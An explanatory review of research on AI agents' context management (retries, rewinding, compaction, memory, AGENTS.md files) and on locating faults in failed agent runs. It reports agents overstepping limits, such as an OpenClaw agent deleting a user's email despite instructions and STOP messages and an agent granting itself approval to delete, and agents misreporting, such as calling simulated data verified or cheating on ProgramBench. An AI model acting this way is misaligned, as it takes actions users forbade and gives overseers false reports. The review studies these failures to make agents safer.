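The first column is the usual baseline for systems that repair their own code, but it is misleading because a model that samples its answers will solve more problems if it tries more often. If it has a 30% chance of solving a given problem, at least one of nine independent attempts will succeed 96% of the time. Test feedback gained the smallest model 12.2 points over this baseline, while the fresh retry gained 18.3 points with no feedback. The model therefore scored 6.1 points lower with test feedback than with fresh retries.

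The second and third retry conditions differ only in the test result, which had no measurable effect at any size. Verma's explanation is anchoring. With the old program in view, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Extra code in the prompt doesn't seem to be the problem by itself, because adding solved examples of other problems had no significant effect on accuracy.

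At 7 billion parameters, the four conditions were statistically tied. Verma also tested two DeepSeek models and an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model, and found that the loss from seeing the old program shrank steadily as first attempts improved (a correlation of 0.96 over six configurations). Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that fails fewer problems has fewer on which to lose points. As a share of the problems each model first failed, the loss was 14% to 18% in the four weakest configurations, 11% in DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the largest Qwen. The loss therefore seems to shrink in better models, though the evidence for this comes from only two of them.

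That makes it risky to apply the result to GPT-6 or Claude Fable. A frontier model writes better first attempts and can probably make better use of a test result. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, failed solutions also hurt GPT-5's performance far less than that of weaker models.

The tasks also suit fresh retries unusually well. A short function takes almost no work to rewrite, whereas a coding agent 100 steps into a job would lose everything it had learned about the project if it started over. In a real codebase, an error can also reveal a fact that isn't in the instructions, such as which notation the documentation tool accepts. And some tasks are too hard for the agent either way. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gave a coding agent 20 attempts with its ordinary context and 20 with a refreshed one. The agent succeeded once with the ordinary context and never with the refreshed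 one, although it failed in different ways.

### The lesson without the program

Verma always showed the test results together with the old program, so the experiment can't tell us whether the results would have helped without it. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, separated advice from the failed code. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes. After each failure, they reset the scene and let the model try again, up to five times. The share of 252 failures from which it recovered varied enormously:

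| What the model received | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Short guidance, without the failed program | 85.3% |
| Nothing new (fresh retry) | 68.3% |
| Short guidance and the failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The guidance consisted of a diagnosis and a few rules, such as grasping the object before lifting it. It worked better than either a fresh retry or a repair of the old code. The repair condition (last row) may have done poorly partly because it asked for an edit, while the other two asked for a new program.

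Guidance written for a different kind of failure on the same task worked just as well (86.1%) as guidance written for the actual failure, and so did one fixed set of rules per task. A prompt that included the fixed rules from the start also raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although its wording differed in other ways too. Much of the apparent learning from mistakes probably came from instructions that the original prompt should have contained.

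A lesson can also be wrong. In one task, the robot had to grasp a nut by its rim, but the guidance told it to grasp objects at the centre. The recovery rate was 82.5% with the guidance and 97.5% without it. A harness that replaces a failed attempt with a note adds a claim that may be wrong, and the model can no longer check it against the attempt.

### Editing the assistant's side of a conversation

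Two studies tested the broader question of whether a model needs its earlier replies at all. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from two public collections. They had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the same user messages with different versions of the history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one the same model had written from the full history.

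Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. The answers were also about 25% shorter, because the models went over less of what had already been said. Keeping only the latest exchange often did about as well as keeping the full history. Removing all the assistant's replies lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's messages as well lowered it a lot. So little history was enough partly because 36% of the later user messages made sense by themselves. An agent's steps usually depend on one another more than these messages did.

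Huang and colleagues also describe mistakes that carried over from old replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a data-plotting method, and later for code using a different method, t-SNE. The model reused a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. A second model flagged similar errors in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This shows that the length of the context didn't cause the errors. The result is otherwise unsurprising, because the replacement removed the replies the errors came from.

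In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the split instructions from Laban and colleagues' experiment, in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. They took finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again from the same user messages. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577.

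The shorter context doesn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated the neutral text until it was as long as the original replies. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version.

The average effect was small because large gains and losses mostly cancelled out. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong grading, the neutral text turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15%). About a quarter of all outcomes changed, and the net gain was 108 successes in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. Scores rose by 0.22 on calls to software tools and fell by 0.13 on Python functions. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model that did clearly worse without its earlier replies.

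Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. This is compatible with the gain of 0.027 because it covers only conversations with a poor result, where scores had much room to rise and little to fall, and it counts a conversation if any one of about six replacements helped. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the individual replacements helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm.

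The 63.7% is probably too high because each replay gives the model another attempt at a task it had failed, and the researchers compared the result with the original conversation instead of an unedited replay. If an unedited replay had a 10% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 47% of the time. The researchers used the model's least random setting, but some randomness remained. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

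Even so, the results are evidence against both deleting everything and keeping everything, but they don't yet show which replies a harness should delete. Older replies were not clearly more harmful than recent ones, and the researchers could identify a harmful reply only by removing it and grading the new outcome.

### Returning to an earlier state with a note

A failed attempt can leave damage outside the context too. An agent that has overwritten a file won't get it back by forgetting that it did so. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores both the context and the files, and keeps a short account of what went wrong. It works as follows:

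1. Each time the model is about to choose a step, the system saves the context and the state of the agent's working folder.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it looks through a list of these checkpoints and picks one from before the trouble began.
3. It writes a note on the abandoned attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be false and what to try instead.
4. The system restores the files and the context from the checkpoint, adds this note and any earlier ones, and lets the agent continue.

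In one of their examples, rewinding worked better than carrying on or restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on tried to recreate the malformed files but couldn't match the originals, and met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning, with notes, got the files back but lost its finished repairs each time, and met eight requirements after 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, used the right setting and met all ten.

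The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had failed to meet. They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, files not restored | 43.9% |
| Files restored, context not restored | 65.9% |
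| Both restored, no note | 51.2% |

Rewinding without a note was worse than not rewinding at all. We would expect this from Gumaan's result, because the agent returned to the context that had led to the failed attempt, with no new information to change its approach. The two partial versions are harder to interpret. If the system restores the files but not the context, the agent still sees a record of edits that no longer exist. That mismatch, rather than anchoring on the failed attempt, may explain the lower score.

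The large gain also depends on the choice of tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that the agent can't undo without AgentRewind, such as deleting data or overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 70.8% for restarting with notes. None of the strategies had a fixed limit on steps or tokens, so some may have done more work than others. In a fairer comparison, which started from the same 50 dead ends, carrying on recovered from 8% of them and rewinding from 30%.

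*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a different compromise for coding agents. When a predictor classifies a run as likely to fail, the system starts a new run without the old history but makes the earlier code changes available as an optional, unverified patch. This preserves useful work without restoring the reasoning behind it, though a model that opens the patch could still anchor on it.

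Both designs need some sign that the attempt is failing, and AgentRewind got an unusually good one from the hidden checks. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the working folder. If an agent emails a customer and then rewinds, the customer still has the email but the restored context has no record of it, so the agent may send it again unless its note mentions the email.

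## What is lost when context is summarised or stored?

Even if everything in an agent's context is accurate, a long run eventually produces more text than the window holds, or more than the model handles well. The harness then has to shorten it, usually by compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the common version:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the context with a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
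2. Once the context passes the limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far.
3. It starts a new context with the general instructions, the summary and a message to continue. Some harnesses also keep the last few turns.
4. The agent carries on, and the model no longer receives the old history.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which open models turned histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Histories a tenth as long produced summaries of nearly the same length.

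*KVMem* (2026) states the basic limit of summarisation. If two different histories have the same summary, the model can't determine from the summary which one happened. Summarising also requires choosing what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need.

Other methods lose different things:

| Method | What stays in the context | What the agent can get back | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
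| Summary | The summary | Anything still in files or online | Instructions and reasons found only in the conversation |
| Hiding old tool results | Instructions, reasoning and the tool calls | Results it can reproduce by repeating the call | Results that have since changed, such as a test run before an edit |
| Saving the history to a file | A summary and the file's location | Everything, if it looks | Nothing, in principle |
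| Notes in files | Whatever notes it loads | What it wrote down | What it didn't think to write down |
| Separate search agent | The findings | The sources, by searching again | Doubts and contrary evidence the searcher left out |

### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By Yue's account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

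The agent evidently retained the task but lost the condition that it should wait. Yue's screenshot shows a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a "keep list". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and anything on the list.

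AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself, and it may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. Losing the original instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she messaged it to stop three times in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". She finally had to kill the processes on the computer running it. The screenshot doesn't show whether the harness had passed her messages to the model.

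Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. One of their sessions went as follows:

1. The user asked for suggestions of what to delete, such as newsletters and promotions, and told the agent not to act until told to.
2. The agent read through the inbox and deleted nothing.
3. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the instruction to wait.
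4. The user sent a message to continue, and the agent deleted ten emails.

Replacing the original history with the summary changes the meaning of "keep going" from "keep suggesting" to "start deleting". The same summary could have described a conversation in which the user asked for immediate deletion, so the agent had no way to know that this user had not asked for it.

The researchers made 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, with differently worded messages. The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations, though it had deleted none before compaction. Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations from summaries that lacked the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 from summaries that kept it (8%).

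When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it, and in another it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. Restoring a lost rule therefore helps a lot, but a harness that blocks the delete tool until the user approves would be safer than any wording in the context.

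### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions of this kind, such as using metric units or showing a draft before sending it. They inserted each one into long histories and checked whether it was still there after compaction. On average, only 17% survived. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its survival rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

In one set of agent histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 80% of the instructions given near the end, 57% of those in the middle and 36% of those at the start, where users usually state their conditions.

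Salle and colleagues found a much lower rate of loss in 44 real Claude Code sessions. Of 269 requirements that users had stated, the next summary kept 81%. The difference may be partly because Wang and colleagues added the same 15 instructions to existing histories, so an instruction often had little to do with the text around it. But their summarisers also kept at most 28.6% of the requirements that occurred naturally in coding histories, so weaker models probably contributed too.

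In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If every compaction dropped items at these rates, independently of the others, a requirement about what to build would have a 73% chance of surviving five compactions, and an instruction about how to work would have an 11% chance.

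Salle and colleagues also looked at runs on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The task has three rules against cheating, including one against using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the harness's instructions explicitly required constraints to be kept. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. Some of the increase may come from the mix of models, since those that compact most often supply most of the later summaries. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules didn't cause it.

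Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the user's conditions. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that the best summaries are briefs for the remaining work instead of accounts of what has happened. Following that advice may well make the model more likely to finish the task but also cause it to drop even more of the user's conditions.

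A harness can meet both aims by storing the conditions separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of lasting instructions, which the harness added after each summary. The list included 90% to 95% of those instructions. On questions with two possible actions, 93% to 96% of choices followed the instruction, up from about 54%.

### Whether the work survives

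Losing rules doesn't necessarily lower an agent's score. On Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted the context at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, even though the lower limit led to 15 or more compactions per run for GPT-5.4. The sample was small, with a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each.

None of the alternatives tested, including saving the full history to a file, beat the ordinary summary. A saved history helps only if the agent looks in it, and an agent that has lost a rule from its context has no reason to search for it. Some cheaper methods lowered performance. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 both when the harness removed reasoning traces before summarising and when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. Neither change clearly hurt Opus 4.6's performance.

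Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with the files but no summary |
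|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in the files it has edited, which it can reread. At the earliest compaction point, the summary was no better than having no history. A search agent's progress is mostly in its context, so the later the compaction, the more progress it can lose. The same distinction explains much of the disagreement with Salle and colleagues, whose tasks all left the agent's work on disk.

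The 56.7% figure probably overstates the damage. After compaction, the agent could take only as many steps as the original successful run had left, so repeating even a little work could make it fail. The coding histories also averaged under 9,000 tokens, far shorter than anything a harness would normally compact.

The failures took two forms. When a summary left out information or progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent tended to stop too early. Leaving out a single "probably" in this way makes the summary false as well as incomplete. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that exact numbers and exceptions to general rules are among the first details a summary loses.

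### Hiding old tool results

Tool results make up most of a coding agent's context, and the agent can often get them again. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a much simpler method than summarising. They kept all the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short note saying it had been left out. They compared this method with regular summaries and with the full history on 500 real software issues. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

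| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Older turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

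Hiding old results roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups, and agents solved about as many issues this way as they did with summaries. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, however, both methods significantly lowered the solve rate, and summarising lowered it more.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 when results were hidden instead. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect the runs were longer because summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up.

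Hiding old results only slows the context's growth, so a very long run eventually needs summaries. In a small test, hiding results and summarising only as a last resort cost 7% less than hiding alone. The number of recent results to keep also depends on the harness. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, which needed 58. These tests used 2025 models, but Salle and colleagues found that clearing old results before summarising performed similarly to ordinary summarising with newer models too.

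### Sending a separate agent to search

A harness can also keep bulky text out of the main context from the start. In the README task, the main agent could ask a second agent where the bike shed connects to the rest of the system. The second agent might read 40 files in its own context and send back two sentences. Claude Code does this when Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a smaller model look for particular files. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a related method in which the model writes a program that calls several tools and returns only the final result.

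The main agent then has to rely on a summary of text it has never seen. If one of the 40 files contradicted the others and the searcher didn't mention it, the main agent has no sign that there is anything to check. In a study by Yang, Song and colleagues, agents adopted 40% of the false findings that a second agent gave them. The main agent can repeat the search, or read the sources itself if the findings name them. The searcher, in turn, has only the conditions that the main agent passes on.

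Salle and colleagues leave comparing separate agents with compaction to future work. Until someone compares the two under the same harness, the main argument for separate agents is that they save context space.

### Rewriting the same notes

Some agents keep notes on how to do a type of task and rewrite them after each attempt. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, which worked through tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 rewrites, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

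This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. But every full rewrite carries the risk, because one bad summary can erase everything learned before it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to store the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. After each attempt, a model proposes a few new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so one bad update can damage only a few items. Across their agent tests, this method scored 10.6% higher on average than the methods they compared it with. They argue that models do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones, which conflicts with Horthy's advice to keep the context small unless the extra detail is relevant.

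### Mistakes in memory

Detailed notes also preserve mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that save each task with their solution and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. The agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini, followed these examples closely. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new solution resembled the stored solution. A wrong solution could therefore lead to another, which the agent also saved. The table shows the percentage of tasks done correctly under four rules for what to save.

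| What the agent saved | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its first 100 to 180 examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every solution | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Solutions that an automatic check approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Solutions that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agent performed worse when it saved everything than when it saved nothing new. To test whether wrong records were the cause, the researchers replaced the stored driving solutions with correct ones as the agent retrieved them, and performance improved immediately.

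The last row shows what a perfect check could achieve, but a real agent rarely has a known answer to check against. Using a poor check to choose what to delete can also make results worse. Removing records that had led to bad results raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% with the strict check, but lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% with the automatic one.

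Deleting a wrong record may not be enough if the agent has already drawn a general rule from it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes new attempts, and the agent then derives the same rule from those attempts. They got better results by keeping only the original records and working out new guidance for each task.

Memory can lose conditions, as summaries can. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which tidying up memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each stored claim with what it authorised prevented the resulting unauthorised actions. The review also cites a case in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory.

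### Instruction files

AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are files of standing instructions that a harness loads when a coding agent starts work. More than 60,000 public projects have one. They typically describe the project's layout, tools and conventions. Many harnesses offer a command that has the agent write the file.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 issues from well-known projects and 138 issues from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such a file.

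| Who wrote the file | Projects | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Well known | −0.5% | +20% |
| The agent | Less familiar | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | Less familiar | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant on its own, but the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files. (The paper puts that gap at 7% in its introduction, though its averages imply 4.4.)

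The likely reason is that the files added different information. Nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote contained an overview of the project, which an agent can put together by looking around, and agents with an overview didn't reach the relevant files any sooner. Developers can write down what the code doesn't show, such as which tool to use, and agents followed such instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost.

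*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness from developer-written files in three Python projects. It could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, so it doesn't contradict the small benefit that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The two studies differ more on effort, because one way of supplying the file in the second study reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. A file can evidently lead an agent to test more or less, depending on its contents and how the harness presents them.

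Both studies judged success mainly by whether the code passed its tests. That measure leaves out much of what developers want from these files, such as following a naming convention or not touching a certain folder. Summaries drop these kinds of instruction most often, but a rule in the file remains available after any number of compactions if the harness reloads the file each time. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the project doesn't already state elsewhere. A short file is also easier to keep up to date, and an obsolete line about the old server would mislead the agent in every new session.

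## How can faults in an agent's context be found?

Once someone knows the diagram is wrong, they can easily find the old server by opening the README. Finding the fault is harder in a run of 200 steps, because the wrong answer appears at the end and the false statement, missing fact or dropped condition that caused it may be at any earlier step.

### Where faults enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. All but seven of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts at research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against it in the text before or after, and what the agents did with that evidence.

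In the Who&When runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run's length.

| Kind of fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Made-up fact, result or placeholder | 25 |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 |
| Garbled handover between agents | 8 |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 |
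| Defective task description | 4 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 |

Most of these faults began with the agents themselves, not with a false document that someone had given them.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence but either never mentioned it (41 runs) or mentioned it and carried on (19 runs). One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

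The study sampled only failed runs, so its 88% can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore such evidence in general. If an agent had used the evidence to fix its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included successful runs too. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs of coding, computer-use and science agents. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Coding agents often recovered without noticing, because feedback from their environment caught what their reasoning had missed. Computer-use agents noticed more of their errors but still got stuck.

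### Waiting for Alex Turner

Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run outside their sample, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

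The agent had received evidence of its mistake in two tool results. Each "still waiting" added another statement to the context that implied the message had gone to the right person. Restoring the context to an earlier point would have removed those statements, but it would not have changed the renamed account.

### Which checks would have helped

For each of the 95 runs, the study also assessed which kinds of check would have detected the fault and been able to stop it. More than one kind of check could apply to the same run.

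| Check | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task, its conditions and its limits | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to the agents' shared state. In AgentRewind, rewinding without a note likewise gave worse results than carrying on.

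These are judgements about what a check would have done, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Claude, a language model, made them, with a separate instance reading each run and filling in the record. No person annotated a sample for comparison.

Human labels give some independent support for Claude's choices in the study. These labels come with Who&When and name the step responsible for each failure, and Claude didn't use them. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 of 88 runs and was within one step in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37, often because the false assumption was already in the plan and the step that people blamed merely acted on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step.

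The other part is a simple text search of all the Who&When runs. In 26 of the 58 longer runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the lead agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, yet the human labelers blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of them. The 72% and 88% figures have no comparable check.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. A model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Planning and memory failures became dominant in longer tasks, which is not very surprising, since these tasks have more to plan and remember. The human validation was better than in the 95-run study.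 On 40 runs, the model's agreement with people was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two human annotators scored 0.61 with each other.

But a category doesn't show where to put a check. In the 95-run study, 44 runs fell under "incorrect verification", and their faults had five kinds of origin. Some verifiers had approved an invented fact, and others had correctly checked the solution to the wrong task.

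### Asking a model which step went wrong

The most direct way to locate a fault is to read the run, but this is slow and people don't always agree. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two annotators marking where the first mistake occurred scored 0.73 on the same agreement scale. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) also notes, citing earlier studies, that the reasoning trace may omit what drove a decision.

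A cheaper method is to give the run to another model and ask it to name the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. When Who&When appeared in 2025, the accuracies its creators reported on its two parts were 25.5% and 8.8%, according to Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, give figures for newer models with plain prompting:

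| Model | Short runs (about 9 steps) | Long runs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

Every percentage in the last column is a multiple of 1/28, so the long-run scores appear to come from only 28 runs. If so, the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is four runs.

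More elaborate methods do better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, compared two rankings at step 16 and reported at step 19 that they had five films in common. The correct answer was six. The retrieved table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the fault was in the comparison at step 16.

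With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA named the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% for a plain prompt that gave the same model the whole run. The results were much closer when answers within three steps counted as correct, at 71.7% for DeFA and 68.5% for the plain prompt. Plain prompting may therefore be enough to tell a person where to start reading a long run. It is less useful for short runs, because three steps either way covers most of a nine-step run.

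On the longer, more realistic runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, the best of six frontier models tested as judges found the first mistake in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The six included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on the human labels, so the judges' weakness seems to come at least partly from a lack of training on this task.

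A judge can score well without checking the run. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of failures. Many of those agents had given up, and by convention the labels placed the fault at the step where they gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for an action that had made success impossible, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures.

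Artificial errors create another shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted one error into each run. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple classifier that judged each step only by the words in its reasoning found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. The classifier couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run, so the inserted errors must have had recognisable wording. DeFA's 80.3% on a selection of Who&When Pro runs is therefore weaker evidence than its lower score on natural failures.

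### Changing one step and running again

Reading a finished run can show that a mistake came before the failure, but the run might have failed without it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the agent to that point, changing only the suspected fault and letting it continue. They criticize *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* because its category for accumulated errors comes entirely from reading finished runs.

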